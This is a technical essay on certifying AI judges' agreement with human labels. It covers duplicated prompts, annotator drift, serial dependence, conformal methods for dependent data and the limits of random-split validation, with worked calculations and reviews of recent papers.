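Arena describes 65% inconsistently, once as the share of prompts that had appeared before and once as the share that had not. Only the second fits its other figures. If 35% of prompts were repeats, and 60% of those repeats came from the same user on the same day, removing the same-day repeats would leave 65/79, or 82%, unique, close to the 80% that Arena reports. Arena considers this kind of repetition encouraging, partly because the same user votes more consistently. But when the labels are used to certify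 a judge, that consistency is a source of dependence, because the labels share a prompt, an annotator and a day.

WildChat contains a much larger cluster. Naous and colleagues found one template in as many as 81,196 of its 478,498 English conversations, or about 17%. Removing all the near-duplicates they identified left 384,336 conversations.

These duplication rates alone are not enough to calculate a design effect, which also depends on cluster sizes. Suppose de-duplication would remove 100 of 500 items. If 100 prompts appear twice and 300 appear once, the effective sample size at ρ = 0.5 is 417. If one prompt appears 101 times and 399 appear once, the effective sample size is 45. A small random sample also tends to separate items from the same small cluster, as it does labels from the same annotator, but a template that makes up 17% of the conversations will contribute about 85 of 500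 items however large the source is.

### A count that finds almost no repeats

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, reports an apparently opposite result for Chatbot Arena. Lee took model pairs with at least 200 votes that picked a winner and grouped the votes by model pair and question ID. More than 99.9% of the groups contained a single vote, and only one contained two. Allowing for correlation within prompts barely changed the standard errors.

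Both findings can be true because Singh and colleagues compared prompt texts regardless of the opposing model, while Lee counted question IDs within one pair of models. With 100 models there are 4,950 possible pairs. If 25 people type the same prompt and Arena picks the pairs at random, the chance that at least two of them see the same pair is about 6%, so the prompt will usually appear only once within any pair. Counting IDs would also miss repeats if Arena assigns a new ID each time someone types the same text.

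Counting within pairs is right for Lee's purpose of finding how many votes it takes to show that people prefer one model to another, because each such comparison uses votes on one pair. A judge's calibration set normally pools many pairs, so the same 25 votes form a single cluster. Lee's result therefore doesn't justify treating the pooled items as independent.

### One template among 500 items

Suppose a judge decides 500 calibration items, of which 400 have distinct prompts and 100 are copies of one template. The disagreement indicators for any two copies have a correlation of 0.5, and all other items are independent. By the formula for unequal clusters,

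design effect = 1 + 0.5 × [(400 × 1² + 100²)/500 − 1] = 10.9

effective sample size = 500/10.9 ≈ 46

At ρ = 0.5, the hundred copies are worth only 100/50.5, or about two independent items, yet they get a fifth of the weight in the observed disagreement rate. Most of the estimate's variance therefore comes from this one template. Deleting 99 of the copies would leave 401 independent items and make the estimate far more precise.

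As in the annotator example, a judge whose true agreement is exactly 85% would pass about 9% of the time if the 500 items were independent. With the template, it would pass nearly half the time if the template's disagreement rate is drawn from a beta distribution with a mean of 15% and ρ = 0.5. Most templates drawn from this distribution cause almost no disagreements, so the copies usually add a hundred easy items.

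The WildChat template is almost as dominant. If 85 of 500 items were copies of it and the rest were distinct, the effective sample size at ρ = 0.5 would be about 61. Ten greetings among the 500 would reduce it only to about 459.

### When deleting copies is a mistake

The calculation above treats the template as one random draw from all the templates that might have appeared. That is reasonable if a single user's script produced the copies and future traffic will contain some other script, or none. But if thousands of people use the template and will keep using it, the template is a permanent part of what the judge has to grade.

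If the template makes up a fifth of future traffic, a random sample of 500 items should contain about 100 copies. If different users send the copies independently, all 500 items are independent draws from that traffic, and the binomial certificate needs no correction for the template. As with a fixed list of prompts, differences between templates no longer add sampling error.

Deleting the copies would now certify the wrong population. For example, let the judge disagree with people on 10% of the distinct prompts and 45% of the template's items. Its disagreement rate across all traffic is

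0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 45% = 17%

so it should fail an 85% target. After de-duplication, the calibration set has 401 items and the binomial test allows 50 disagreements. The expected number is only about 40, and the judge passes about 95% of the time. With all the copies left in, it would pass less than 1% of the time. De-duplication has turned a rare error into a near certainty.

*Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) describes how Arena limits its most common prompts, mostly greetings, to 25 occurrences each. The limit affects about 1,000 prompts and removes about 8.6% of the votes. Li and colleagues wanted to stop greetings from distorting a leaderboard, and they published the votes with duplicates tagged so other researchers can treat them differently. A cap is a compromise. In the 500-item example, a cap of 25 would improve precision but still underweight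 the template if it makes up a fifth of traffic.

| Treatment of the 100 copies | Template's share of the calibration set | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all, template is a random draw | 20% | 46 |
| Keep 25, template is a random draw | 5.9% | 249 |
| Keep one | 0.25% | 401 |
| Keep all, template is a fixed fifth of traffic | 20% | 500 |

If the template's share of deployment traffic differs from its share of the calibration set, the evaluator should treat the template as a stratum, a part of the population with its own estimate and a known weight. Let w be the template's share of the items the judge will decide. The overall disagreement rate is

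R = w × R_template + (1 − w) × R_other

The weight w must be the template's share of decided items, because the judge may abstain more often on one group than on the other. If the template makes up 20% of traffic and the judge decides 90% of its items but only 60% of the others, w is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.48), or about 27%. The evaluator can estimate w from unlabeled deployment logs, since seeing whether the judge abstained requires no human label.

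Estimating the two groups separately is somewhat less precise. Suppose the judge disagrees with people on 36 of the 400 distinct prompts and 25 of the 100 copies. The pooled binomial test at δ = 0.1 gives an upper bound of 14.3%, so the judge passes. A simple stratified bound takes the weighted average of the two groups' upper bounds, each computed at an error level of 0.05. These are about 11.7% and 33.1%, which combine to 16% when w is 20%, so the judge fails. A more refined method of combining the groups could give a tighter bound.

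In return, an evaluator can update the stratified estimate when traffic changes. If the template's share rises to 40%, the estimated disagreement rate becomes 0.6 × 9% + 0.4 × 25% = 15.4%, and the pooled bound of 14.3% no longer applies. An evaluator who can't predict the share can require both groups to meet the target separately, because any weighted average of two rates below 15% is also below 15%. The template could then have at most 8 disagreements among its 100 items, unless the judge abstains on it altogether.

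Stratifying by template doesn't remove other dependence among the copies. If one person sent half of a template's copies, or many of them contain the same inserted text, the estimate for that template still needs a correction for those clusters.

### Copies shared with other datasets

Copies of prompts within the calibration set mainly affect the precision of the observed disagreement rate. Copies shared with the judge's training data can make that rate too low on average, because the judge may have learned the answers people preferred. De-duplicating the calibration set alone does not correct this bias.

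Mu and colleagues measured this effect for text classifiers by keeping each test set fixed and removing matching posts from the training set. On Twitter 16, a collection of 818 posts for detecting false rumors, removing exact duplicates lowered the F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) from 62.6 to 51.9, and removing near-duplicates as well lowered it to 43.0. The score barely changed on most of the other datasets, and it rose by about two points on one collection of hateful tweets.

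Training on similar prompts can also raise a model's scores, even without exact copies. Singh and colleagues trained chat models that differed only in their mix of training data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on a set of Arena prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%, while scores on a general knowledge test fell slightly. The experiment did not test judges or separate the effect of repeated prompts from that of familiar topics and styles. But a judge trained on Arena votes could agree with people more often on Arena calibration items than on questions from other sources.

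Copies shared between the calibration set and a held-out test set also weaken the test. If both sets contain the same unusually easy template, the test will confirm a certificate that depends on it. Splitting the data by user does not guarantee that the texts differ. Naous and colleagues split WildChat by user after de-duplicating it and still found a 4.19% overlap in seven-word sequences between the opening prompts of the training and test sets, although some of that overlap may be common phrases.

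Repeated prompts in a calibration set are harmless if they recur at the same rate in deployment, but that rate can change. New prompts on Arena dropped sharply in the week of August 8, 2024, when an update to GPT-4o came out and many users retried the "strawberry" question. A calibration set from that week would give the question much more weight than it has in an ordinary month.

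## Labels collected in time order, and calibration by blocks

A calibration set collected during a week when everyone asks about "strawberry" is unusual because of its timing. Labels collected close together can also be related when their prompts have nothing in common. A tired annotator may misjudge several items in a row, or the annotation queue may contain runs of similar items, such as forty coding questions followed by forty poems. In both cases the labels have serial dependence, meaning that the judge and annotator are more likely to disagree on an item if they disagreed on the one before.

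Labels can be serially dependent even when the process that produces them is stable. The annotator tires and recovers, and coding questions come and go, while the long-run disagreement rate stays the same. Statisticians call such a sequence of labels stationary, meaning that the joint distribution of any run of consecutive labels does not depend on when the run starts. A lasting change is a distribution shift. If a company revises its guidelines halfway through labeling, the earlier labels reflect a standard that nobody will apply in deployment.

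### How annotators change while they label

Most of the evidence concerns human labels rather than judge–human disagreements. For CIFAR-10H, 2,571 crowdworkers each labeled 200 small photographs in a recorded order. Their average accuracy was 94.9%, but *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) reports that some people's accuracy changed considerably within a session. One annotator improved over the first images, was nearly perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and then partly recovered. To simulate drift, the paper chose annotators whose accuracy changed like this, so its examples show that these patterns occur but not how common they are.

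Labelers' standards can also diverge over weeks. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Tweet length made almost no difference, so harder tweets are an unlikely explanation. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three students labeled within the same minute and 0.65 on tweets they labeled more than a day apart.

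That difference is consistent with standards that change from day to day, but it doesn't prove that they do. The later batches had both longer gaps and lower agreement, so something else about them could be responsible. Agreement of 0.98 is also high enough to suggest that students working at the same time may have talked to each other, although they could not see each other's labels.

Abdulmumin and colleagues also looked for "autopilot" labeling, in which an annotator keeps giving the same label. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the last batches. Some runs occur by chance, however. The final dataset is about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, and independent labels in those proportions would have an average run length of

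1/(1 − 0.15² − 0.42² − 0.43²) ≈ 1.6

The late runs are therefore only slightly longer than expected by chance. They imply a correlation of roughly 0.05 to 0.15 between consecutive labels, or less if the late batches contained more tweets of one kind.

Sometimes an annotator's standard changes abruptly between sessions. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked uses of antithesis in research papers, and one of the possible labels was "annoying". One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels was flat within each batch but rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labeled on different days. Two batches are too few to tell whether the change was temporary or lasting. A return to 5.6% on a third day would have suggested a session effect.

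The researchers also hid 80 repeated items in the queue. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* calls the share of repeats that receive the same answer temporal consistency. The annotator whose rate jumped was consistent on 67 of the 80. Two of that annotator's labels changed to "annoying" and none changed from it, too few to confirm or rule out a new standard. The other annotator was consistent on only 61, but three labels changed to "annoying" and four changed from it. Low consistency can therefore reflect random indecision, and an evaluator who wants to detect drift should check whether the changes go mostly in one direction.

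More direct evidence of changing standards comes from people who grade language model outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine practitioners thought aloud while using a tool that builds automatic checks from a person's grades. They graded GPT-3.5-Turbo's attempts to extract well-known names from tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two people at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns.

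The paper calls this criteria drift. One participant also twice gave a bad grade to be consistent with earlier grades, despite not thinking the output was bad. This makes later labels depend directly on earlier ones. The study was small and did not measure how many grades would have changed under the final criteria, so it can't supply a correlation or an error rate.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) examines whether such changes are genuine or a response to the particular outputs people see. If people are working out what they want, their early labels are out of date, and a practice round before calibration would help. If they are adapting to the outputs, their standards may change again when the outputs do, and a different order of items could have produced different labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers a third possibility, that temporary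 changes in an annotator's state distort preference labels.

### What 500 consecutive labels are worth

The effect of serial dependence on precision depends on the correlations at every distance. Let r₁ be the correlation between the disagreement indicators of neighboring items, r₂ the correlation between items two places apart, and so on. If the sequence is much longer than the dependence lasts, then

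design effect ≈ 1 + 2(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …)

The factor of 2 is there because each item has neighbors on both sides. Suppose r₁, called the lag-one correlation, is 0.3, and the correlation decays geometrically, so r₂ is 0.09 and r₃ is 0.027. The sum is 0.3/0.7, which gives

design effect ≈ 1.3/0.7 ≈ 1.86

effective sample size ≈ 500/1.86 ≈ 269

Suppose instead that 25 sessions produced 20 labels each, and any two labels from the same session have a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, and the effective sample size is about 172. The session correlation is weaker but reduces the effective sample size more because it doesn't fade within a session. Each label's correlations with all the others add up to 1.9 in the session example and 0.86 in the geometric one.

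Under a normal approximation, a judge whose true agreement is exactly 85% passes the binomial test about 17% of the time in the geometric example and 22% in the session example, compared with 9% for 500 independent labels.

Shuffling the finished file leaves the correlations in place and destroys the order that an evaluator needs to estimate them. Randomizing the queue before labeling breaks up runs of similar items, but it can't prevent dependence that comes from the annotator's state, such as fatigue, which affects consecutive labels whatever the items are about.

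### How quickly the past stops mattering

To prove anything about dependent sequences, researchers need a measure of how fast the dependence fades. A common one is the β-mixing coefficient. Let Z₀ be the current item, and compare everything up to Z₀ with everything from a places later onward. Then

β(a) = ‖P(past, future) − P(past) ⊗ P(future)‖_TV

The first term is the true joint distribution of past and future, and the second is the joint distribution they would have if they were independent. The total variation distance, written TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A sequence is β-mixing if β(a) approaches zero as a grows, which means the distant future is almost independent of the past.

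For example, suppose each disagreement indicator depends only on the one before it. After a disagreement, the next item has a 40.5% chance of another, and after an agreement, a 10.5% chance. The overall disagreement rate is then 15%, and the correlation is 0.3 at lag one and decays geometrically. For this sequence

β(a) = 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 × 0.3ᵃ = 0.255 × 0.3ᵃ

which is 0.077 for neighboring items, 0.0006 at a distance of five and practically zero at ten.

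Some sequences never mix, such as the labels in the earlier example where a coin toss picked one annotator for the whole calibration set. The methods below require mixing, so they don't cover an influence that persists through the whole dataset.

### Blocking, as a proof and as a tool

Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data*, keep the ordinary algorithm of split conformal prediction and use blocks only to prove that it still works:

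1. Cut the n calibration scores into 2m consecutive blocks of length a, and consider the odd-numbered and even-numbered blocks separately.
2. Any two odd blocks have at least one even block between them, so they are nearly independent. Replacing all m of them with truly independent blocks changes the probability of any event by at most (m − 1)β(a). The same holds for the even blocks.
3. Apply a standard inequality for sums of independent quantities to the block totals.

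With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of calibration scores below a fixed threshold is within some ε of the true share. If the score does not depend on the calibration data, the average capture rate is then at least 1 − α − ε − δ. Longer blocks are closer to independent, but there are fewer of them, so the proof uses whichever length gives the smallest ε. An evaluator can compute the threshold without choosing a block length.

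Step 3 concerns a single calibration set, so it can also support a high-probability guarantee. Oliveira and colleagues sketch this extension for the method of Bates and colleagues, with α + ε as the limit on the error rate. In principle, the same kind of bound could replace the binomial line in a judge's certificate.

In practice, it is far too loose for 500 labels. With δ = 0.1 and blocks of seven, which is close to the best block size, their formula gives an ε of about 13 percentage points for the geometric example. To be certified at 85%, the judge could then disagree with people on at most about 2% of the calibration items. An effective sample size of 269 needs a margin of only about three points, so most of the 13 points come from the method of proof rather than the correlation.

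Evaluators can also treat each block as a cluster and measure how much the number of disagreements varies between blocks. Sessions are natural blocks. When the correlation fades gradually, there is no natural boundary, and the calculation leaves out correlations between items on either side of a cut. In the geometric example, where the true design effect is 1.86, blocks of 5 would give 1.61 on average, blocks of 10 would give 1.73 and blocks of 20 would give 1.80. Longer blocks reduce this error, but 500 labels make only 25 blocks of 20, and a variance estimated from 25 totals is imprecise.

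### Thinning and its price

A simpler approach is to discard labels until the remaining ones are nearly independent. Zheng and Proutiere (2024), in *Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data*, keep the first calibration item and every K-th one after it, then compute the usual conformal threshold from the n/K items that remain. If the sequence is stationary and independent of the data used to train the model, the average capture rate is at least

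1 − α − 2(n/K)β(K)

The loss depends heavily on K. If the scores mix as fast as the disagreement indicators in the geometric example, keeping every fifth of 500 labels allows a loss of up to 12.4 percentage points, while keeping every eighth allows only 0.2. Zheng and Proutiere choose the K that minimizes the sum of this loss and K/n, which accounts for the excess caution from a small calibration set. In the example, that gives K = 8. In general, the best K grows with the logarithm of n and with the mixing time, which is roughly how long the starting point continues to affect the sequence. They suggest estimating the speed of mixing from the training data.

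Thinning, unlike most methods for dependent data, also helps the high-probability certificate. Running the binomial test on m thinned labels raises the chance of a false certificate by at most (m − 1)β(K), by the replacement argument in step 2. This bound is about six percentage points for K = 5 and 0.1 points for K = 8. It is conservative, since the remaining correlation at K = 5 is only 0.0024.

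The price is the information in the discarded labels.

| Labels kept from 500 | Number left | Correlation between neighbors | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 500 | 0.3 | 269 |
| Every second | 250 | 0.09 | 209 |
| Every third | 167 | 0.027 | 158 |
| Every fifth | 100 | 0.0024 | 100 |
| Every eighth | 62 | 0.00007 | 62 |

Keeping every fifth label leaves 100, while the full set of 500 correlated labels is as informative about the agreement rate as 269 independent ones. With 100 labels, the binomial test allows up to 10 disagreements, and a judge whose true agreement is 90% passes 58% of the time. If the evaluator knew the correlation and kept all 500 labels, the limit would be about 60 disagreements, and the same judge would pass about 87% of the time. Thinning therefore makes sense mainly when the evaluator knows that the dependence fades quickly but can't estimate it well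 enough to correct for it.

Thinning the labels is a poor remedy for session effects. In the session example, keeping every fifth label leaves four per session and reduces the effective sample size from 172 to about 77. Removing the dependence completely would mean keeping one label per session, or 25 in all, and the judge could then have at most one disagreement.

Thinning costs much less if it happens before anyone is paid to label. When the dependence comes from the order of conversations in a log, an evaluator can select every fifth conversation and spend the whole labeling budget on those. This doesn't help when the dependence comes from the annotator, because the selected conversations still reach the same person one after another.

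### Rotating blocks

Ordinary conformal prediction asks whether a new item would look unusual among all possible reorderings of the data. Most reorderings destroy the pattern of a time series, so Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu (2018), in *Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Methods for Predictive Machine Learning*, allow only those that keep neighboring items together. Suppose an evaluator has 500 calibration items and wants to predict the next 20 human verdicts jointly. The procedure is as follows:

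1. Add one candidate list of 20 verdicts to the end of the sequence, and divide the 520 items into 26 blocks of 20.
2. Score how badly the last block fits the judge's predictions.
3. Rotate the sequence by one block at a time, so that each block takes a turn at the end, and compute the score again after each rotation.
4. Keep the candidate list if more than a share α of the 26 arrangements, including the original, score at least as high as the original.

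The prediction set contains every list that survives. If the data are exchangeable, the set contains the true list with probability at least 1 − α. If they are dependent, the guarantee is approximate and requires strong mixing, a somewhat weaker condition than β-mixing. It also requires the score to be close to an ideal one. This is hard to achieve when a model must learn the score from the data, but not when the judge's score is fixed in advance.

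Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest making the block length equal to the number of future items. They also describe a version with overlapping blocks, which rotates the sequence one item at a time and so allows more arrangements.

A judge usually needs a threshold for one future item, so the block length is one. Each rotation then puts a different item last, and with a fixed score, block permutation is the same as ordinary conformal prediction, which ranks the new score among the old ones. The paper's simulations also used blocks of one, with 100 or 200 observations and a target of 90%. The capture rate stayed close to the target except when the correlation between neighboring errors was very high.

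### Why ordinary calibration often keeps its average

Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, explain why a method whose proof needs exchangeability performs so well without it. In any list of n + 1 scores, at most about a fraction α can lie above the 1 − α quantile. The score of a new item at the end of the list therefore has at most about an α chance of exceeding that quantile, if scores in the last position behave much like scores in a randomly chosen one.

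To compare the last position with position k, they cut the sequence after item k and swap the two parts, which puts item k at the end. The swap joins items that were never neighbors, so they delete τ items to leave a gap where the parts meet, and compare the result with the original sequence after a similar deletion. If the dependence fades within τ steps, the two shortened sequences have nearly the same distribution. Deleting τ scores changes the rank of any other score by at most τ, which is a small shift in a long list. For a stationary sequence and a fixed score, the average capture rate therefore falls short of its target by at most

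τ/(n + 1) + 2β(τ + 1)

for whichever τ makes this smallest. (Items on either side of τ deleted ones are τ + 1 places apart.) In the geometric example with 500 labels, the best choice is τ = 4, and the loss is at most 0.9 percentage points. Barber and Pananjady also construct sequences whose loss is a fixed fraction of the bound, so no general result could improve on it by more than a constant factor.

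Simulations by Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the loss is small even under strong dependence. With a target of 90% and data in which each value is a multiple of the previous one plus noise, the capture rate stayed above 89% for multiples up to 0.99 but fell to 81% at 0.999. Ordinary calibration also did well in Zheng and Proutiere's experiments, including one on minute-by-minute exchange rates, where both it and the thinned version reached the target. An evaluator who needs only an average guarantee therefore has little reason to discard labels.

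This reassurance does not extend to the high-probability certificate. It rests on comparing the new item's rank with the ranks of the calibration items, which does not require the calibration quantile to be close to the population quantile. Serial dependence, like clustering by prompt, makes calibration sets vary more from one to another, and a certificate has to allow for that variation.

With 500 independent scores and a 90% target, the capture rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If exceeding the threshold is correlated as in the geometric example, the standard deviation rises to 1.8 points, and in the session example to 2.3. Zheng and Proutiere's bound on the threshold's error shows the same effect, growing with the square root of the mixing time. Because of this extra variation, a judge's chance of a false certificate can rise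 from 9% to 17% while the average capture rate falls by less than one point.

### When the standard has changed for good

None of the methods described here corrects for a lasting change. Suppose a company revises its guidelines after 250 of 500 labels. The judge disagrees with people on 8% of items under the old guidelines and on 18% under the new ones, which will also apply in deployment. The expected number of disagreements is 20 + 45 = 65, just above the binomial test's limit of 64, so the judge passes about 47% of the time, even though it will agree with people on only 82% of items in deployment.

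Thinning keeps the same mixture of old and new labels, and rotating blocks treats the two halves as interchangeable. Oliveira and colleagues extend their analysis to data that change over time, but this lowers the guarantee further, by the distance between the new item's distribution and that of a randomly chosen calibration item. In this example that distance is at least five percentage points, and the evaluator can't calculate it without labels made under the new guidelines.

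Once the 250 later labels exist, it is best to use only them. The binomial test then allows 29 disagreements, and the judge passes less than 1% of the time. These labels may still need a correction for serial dependence.

A revision of written guidelines has a date, but labelers' standards can also change unannounced. To detect this, an evaluator can ask people to label some old items again. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) used this approach in a study where people rated research ideas in two waves, with each participant rating the same control idea both times. The researchers treated any change in the control idea's rating as a change in the participant's standards, and subtracted it from that participant's second-wave ratings of AI-generated ideas. A single control item isn't enough to make this correction for yes-or-no labels, so a judge's evaluator would need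 many repeated items, spread over the whole labeling period. If the labels on those items have moved in one direction, the evaluator should collect new calibration labels.

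## Why repeated random splits do not reveal the problem

Researchers who propose a certificate for AI judges usually test it on a single labeled dataset, which they divide at random into a calibration part and a test part. They choose a threshold on the first part, measure the judge's agreement with people on the second, and repeat this for many random divisions.

### What the published checks found

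Jung and colleagues set δ = 0.1 and drew 500 calibration items in each of 1,000 runs. A run met the target if the judge's agreement on the test items it decided was at least that high. On TL;DR, a set of summary comparisons, 90.8% of runs met a target of 90%. On Chatbot Arena, 91.0% met a target of 85%. On Auto-J, a smaller benchmark where each run used only 392 calibration items, 90.2% met a target of 80%. All three results match the 90% guaranteed by δ = 0.1.

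Badshah and colleagues sampled 2,000 comparisons without ties from each of MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena, and randomly split each sample in half 1,000 times. With a target error of 10%, SCOPE's average error on decided test items was between 9.7% and 9.9% for every judge and dataset.

Weaker procedures fail these checks. When Jung and colleagues trusted GPT-4's stated probabilities without calibration, only 42.0% of runs met the target on TL;DR and 0.1% on Chatbot Arena. Badshah and colleagues also tried tuning the threshold to the calibration error without allowing for sampling error, and one judge's average error on MT-Bench rose to 12.4%.

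Even the binomial certificate has done badly in some tests. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026), Jin, Tao and colleagues repeated the protocol with other judges and an 85% target. In one cascade, the method of Jung and colleagues succeeded in 90.8% of runs on AlpacaEval but only 73.6% on TL;DR and 46.9% on Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Jin and colleagues blame confidence scores that do not rise steadily with human agreement.

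That explanation is doubtful, because under fixed-sequence testing a poor score should reduce coverage rather than produce false certificates. A small test set could lower the success rate, since a good threshold sometimes looks bad on a few hundred items. But with one of the confidence scores, the same cascade decided 58.6% of HH-RLHF items on average and met the target in none of the 1,000 runs, a result too extreme to be explained by a poor score or a small test set. The threshold search may have differed from the one in the proof. Random splits can expose such an error, but not dependence between labels.

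### Why clustering does not change the result

This argument is a derivation, not a published finding. Once the judge has graded every item in a pool, the calibration procedure uses only the judge's confidence on each item and whether its verdict matched the human label. A random split assigns these pairs to the calibration or test part without regard to prompts.

Scrambling the column that records which prompt each item came from leaves the pairs unchanged, so every split produces the same threshold and test result as before. A pool of 600 distinct prompts and a pool of ten answers to each of 60 prompts therefore have exactly the same success rate if they contain the same pairs. The same reasoning applies to annotators and sessions. A success rate of 91% is no evidence that the labels were independent, because the same pairs would produce that rate however they were distributed among prompts,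 annotators or sessions.

A random split makes the calibration and test items exchangeable because the researcher shuffles the pool before dividing it. The exchangeability assumption therefore holds within the experiment, even if it fails between the pool and the prompts that users will send later.

Suppose a pool has 60 prompts with ten answers each. The judge disagrees with people on every answer to nine of the prompts and on no others, so its disagreement rate is exactly 15%. It decides every item at the threshold being tested. The evaluator calibrates on 300 items with a target of 85% agreement and δ = 0.1, so the binomial test allows up to 36 disagreements.

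If the evaluator chooses the 300 items at random, the expected number of disagreements is 45 and the judge passes in about 3% of splits. If the evaluator chooses 30 whole prompts, the judge passes whenever the calibration half contains at most three of the nine bad prompts. The probability of this is

Σ C(30, x) × C(30, 9 − x) / C(60, 9), summed over x = 0 to 3, which is 0.236

Every split that passes on the calibration half fails on the test half, because the 90 disagreements are divided between the two. If at most 36 are in the calibration half, at least 54 of the 300 test items are disagreements, or 18%.

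| How the evaluator picks the calibration half | Standard deviation of disagreements in it | Splits with a false binomial certificate | Average test error when the SCOPE condition passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 random items | 4.4 | 3% | 16.3% |
| 30 whole prompts | 13.9 | 24% | 18.8% |

The last column shows results for the same pool under SCOPE's looser limit of 44 disagreements. The error exceeds 15% even when items are split at random, because this judge's confidence score carries no information. Splitting by prompt makes the excess about three times as large.

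The example is extreme because the answers to each prompt are either all right or all wrong. With a weaker correlation of ρ = 0.3 and the same 90 disagreements, about 16% of whole-prompt splits would produce a false certificate, according to a normal approximation. The figure for random items would still be 3%.

The two kinds of split differ so much because random splitting puts nearly every prompt on both sides. A prompt with ten answers has about a 0.2% chance of all its answers landing in the same half. The random split therefore measures how well the certificate carries over to new answers to the same prompts, while the whole-prompt split measures how well it carries over to new prompts.

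### A thousand splits of one pool

Repeating the split 1,000 times gives a more precise estimate of the success rate for that pool, but the 1,000 calibration sets are not independent. With even splits, any two of them share about half their items.

The pool itself may contain unusually few prompts on which the judge fails. Suppose the judge fails on 18% of the prompts users might send, again on every answer or none. A random pool of 60 prompts will contain six or fewer bad ones about 7% of the time. With six, the pool's disagreement rate is 10%. The binomial test then passes in about 96% of random splits, and the test half almost always confirms the 85% target, even though the judge's agreement on new prompts is only 82%.

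Splitting this pool by whole prompts would not reveal the problem either. The resulting certificates would fail on the test half in just under 10% of splits, which is within the permitted error. Whole-prompt splits measure how much results vary between prompts in the pool, but detecting that the pool as a whole was too easy requires new prompts.

### How recent papers divide their data

Random splitting by item is common in research on judge certificates. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied conformal prediction to give each rating an interval meant to contain the human score. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extended the binomial certificate to judges that choose the best of up to twenty answers. The table, which is not a complete survey of the field, compares their protocols with the three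 already described.

| Paper | Stated assumption | Random splits in the main tests | Groups held out whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | i.i.d. | 1,000, with 500 calibration items (392 on Auto-J) | Models, in one extra test |
| Sheng and colleagues | Exchangeable | 30 even splits | None described |
| Badshah and colleagues | Exchangeable | 1,000 even splits of 2,000 items | None described |
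| Jin and colleagues | Independent samples | 1,000, with 500 calibration items | None described |
| Li and colleagues | "Exchangeable (i.e., i.i.d.)" | 1,000 even splits of about 3,000 items | None described |

None of these protocols holds out whole prompts or whole annotators. For some of the datasets, nearly every prompt appears on both sides of the split. Sheng and colleagues used SummEval, which has sixteen summaries per article, so the chance that a given article is absent from the calibration half is about 1 in 70,000. Their guarantee holds on average, so clustering should have little effect on it.

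Badshah and colleagues sampled 2,000 MT-Bench comparisons, an average of 25 per question. The sample probably includes repeated votes on the same pair of answers. If there are only 1,814 distinct comparisons, as Wang and colleagues counted, at least 186 of the 2,000 must be repeats. A random split can then put one person's vote on a pair of answers in the calibration half and another person's vote on the same pair in the test half.

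Li and colleagues treat exchangeable and i.i.d. as the same thing in their assumption. They then claim that the number of errors has a binomial distribution "under exchangeability", which is not true in general, as the example of the coin toss between two annotators showed. Their success rates, between 90.4% and 97.1% for the new method with ten candidate answers, come from random splits and so can't reveal the difference.

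Jin and colleagues introduce dependence at another point, when they pair examples to train a confidence score. Their theorem about how well the score generalizes assumes that the pairs are i.i.d., but they build 5,000 pairs from about 3,000 examples, so each example appears in more than three pairs on average. Pairs that share an example are dependent, just as comparisons that share a response are.

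Some calibration sets are clustered by design. In *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) collected human preferences for 300 dialogue contexts. Four models replied to each context, and people compared all six pairs of replies, which gave 1,800 items. Cheng and colleagues describe the calibration set as exchangeable. They apply the same decision rule to calibration and test items, but this does not make six comparisons of the same four replies exchangeable with a comparison from a new dialogue. A random split of the 1,800 items into halves would put about 97% of the contexts on both sides.

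### The test that held out models

Only the extra test by Jung and colleagues in the table, which held out models from Chatbot Arena, keeps a group of related items together. With a target of 85%, the success rate was 91.0% in both this test and the ordinary one, but the judge decided only 55.4% of items, compared with 63.2% in the ordinary test.

Jung and colleagues do not mention keeping all votes on a prompt in the same set. Dividing the data by model would not ensure this, because votes on the same prompt usually concern different models and can easily be split between the calibration and test sets. The paper also seems to describe a single random division of the models followed by 1,000 random splits. If so, the success rate reflects only one draw of calibration and test models.

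### When a random split is the right check

Some evaluators only need a certificate for the pool they already have. Suppose a company has 5,000 chatbot answers to grade, pays people to label a random 500, and uses the AI judge to grade the rest. The binomial calculation is almost exact here, no matter how many answers share a prompt, because the labeled answers were chosen at random and the certificate covers only this batch. Repeated random splits test the certificate for exactly this use.

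If every new model will answer the same fixed set of questions, such as the 80 in MT-Bench, the questions are not a source of sampling error and there is no need to hold them out. But the answers will come from new models, and a random split puts answers from the same models in both parts. The check should therefore hold out whole models and keep all the questions in both parts.

Holding out models discards a lot of data. MT-Bench has six models, which form fifteen pairs. Dividing the models into two groups of three leaves three pairs in each group, and the evaluator has to discard the nine pairs that span both groups. Three calibration models are also too few to show how much results vary between models.

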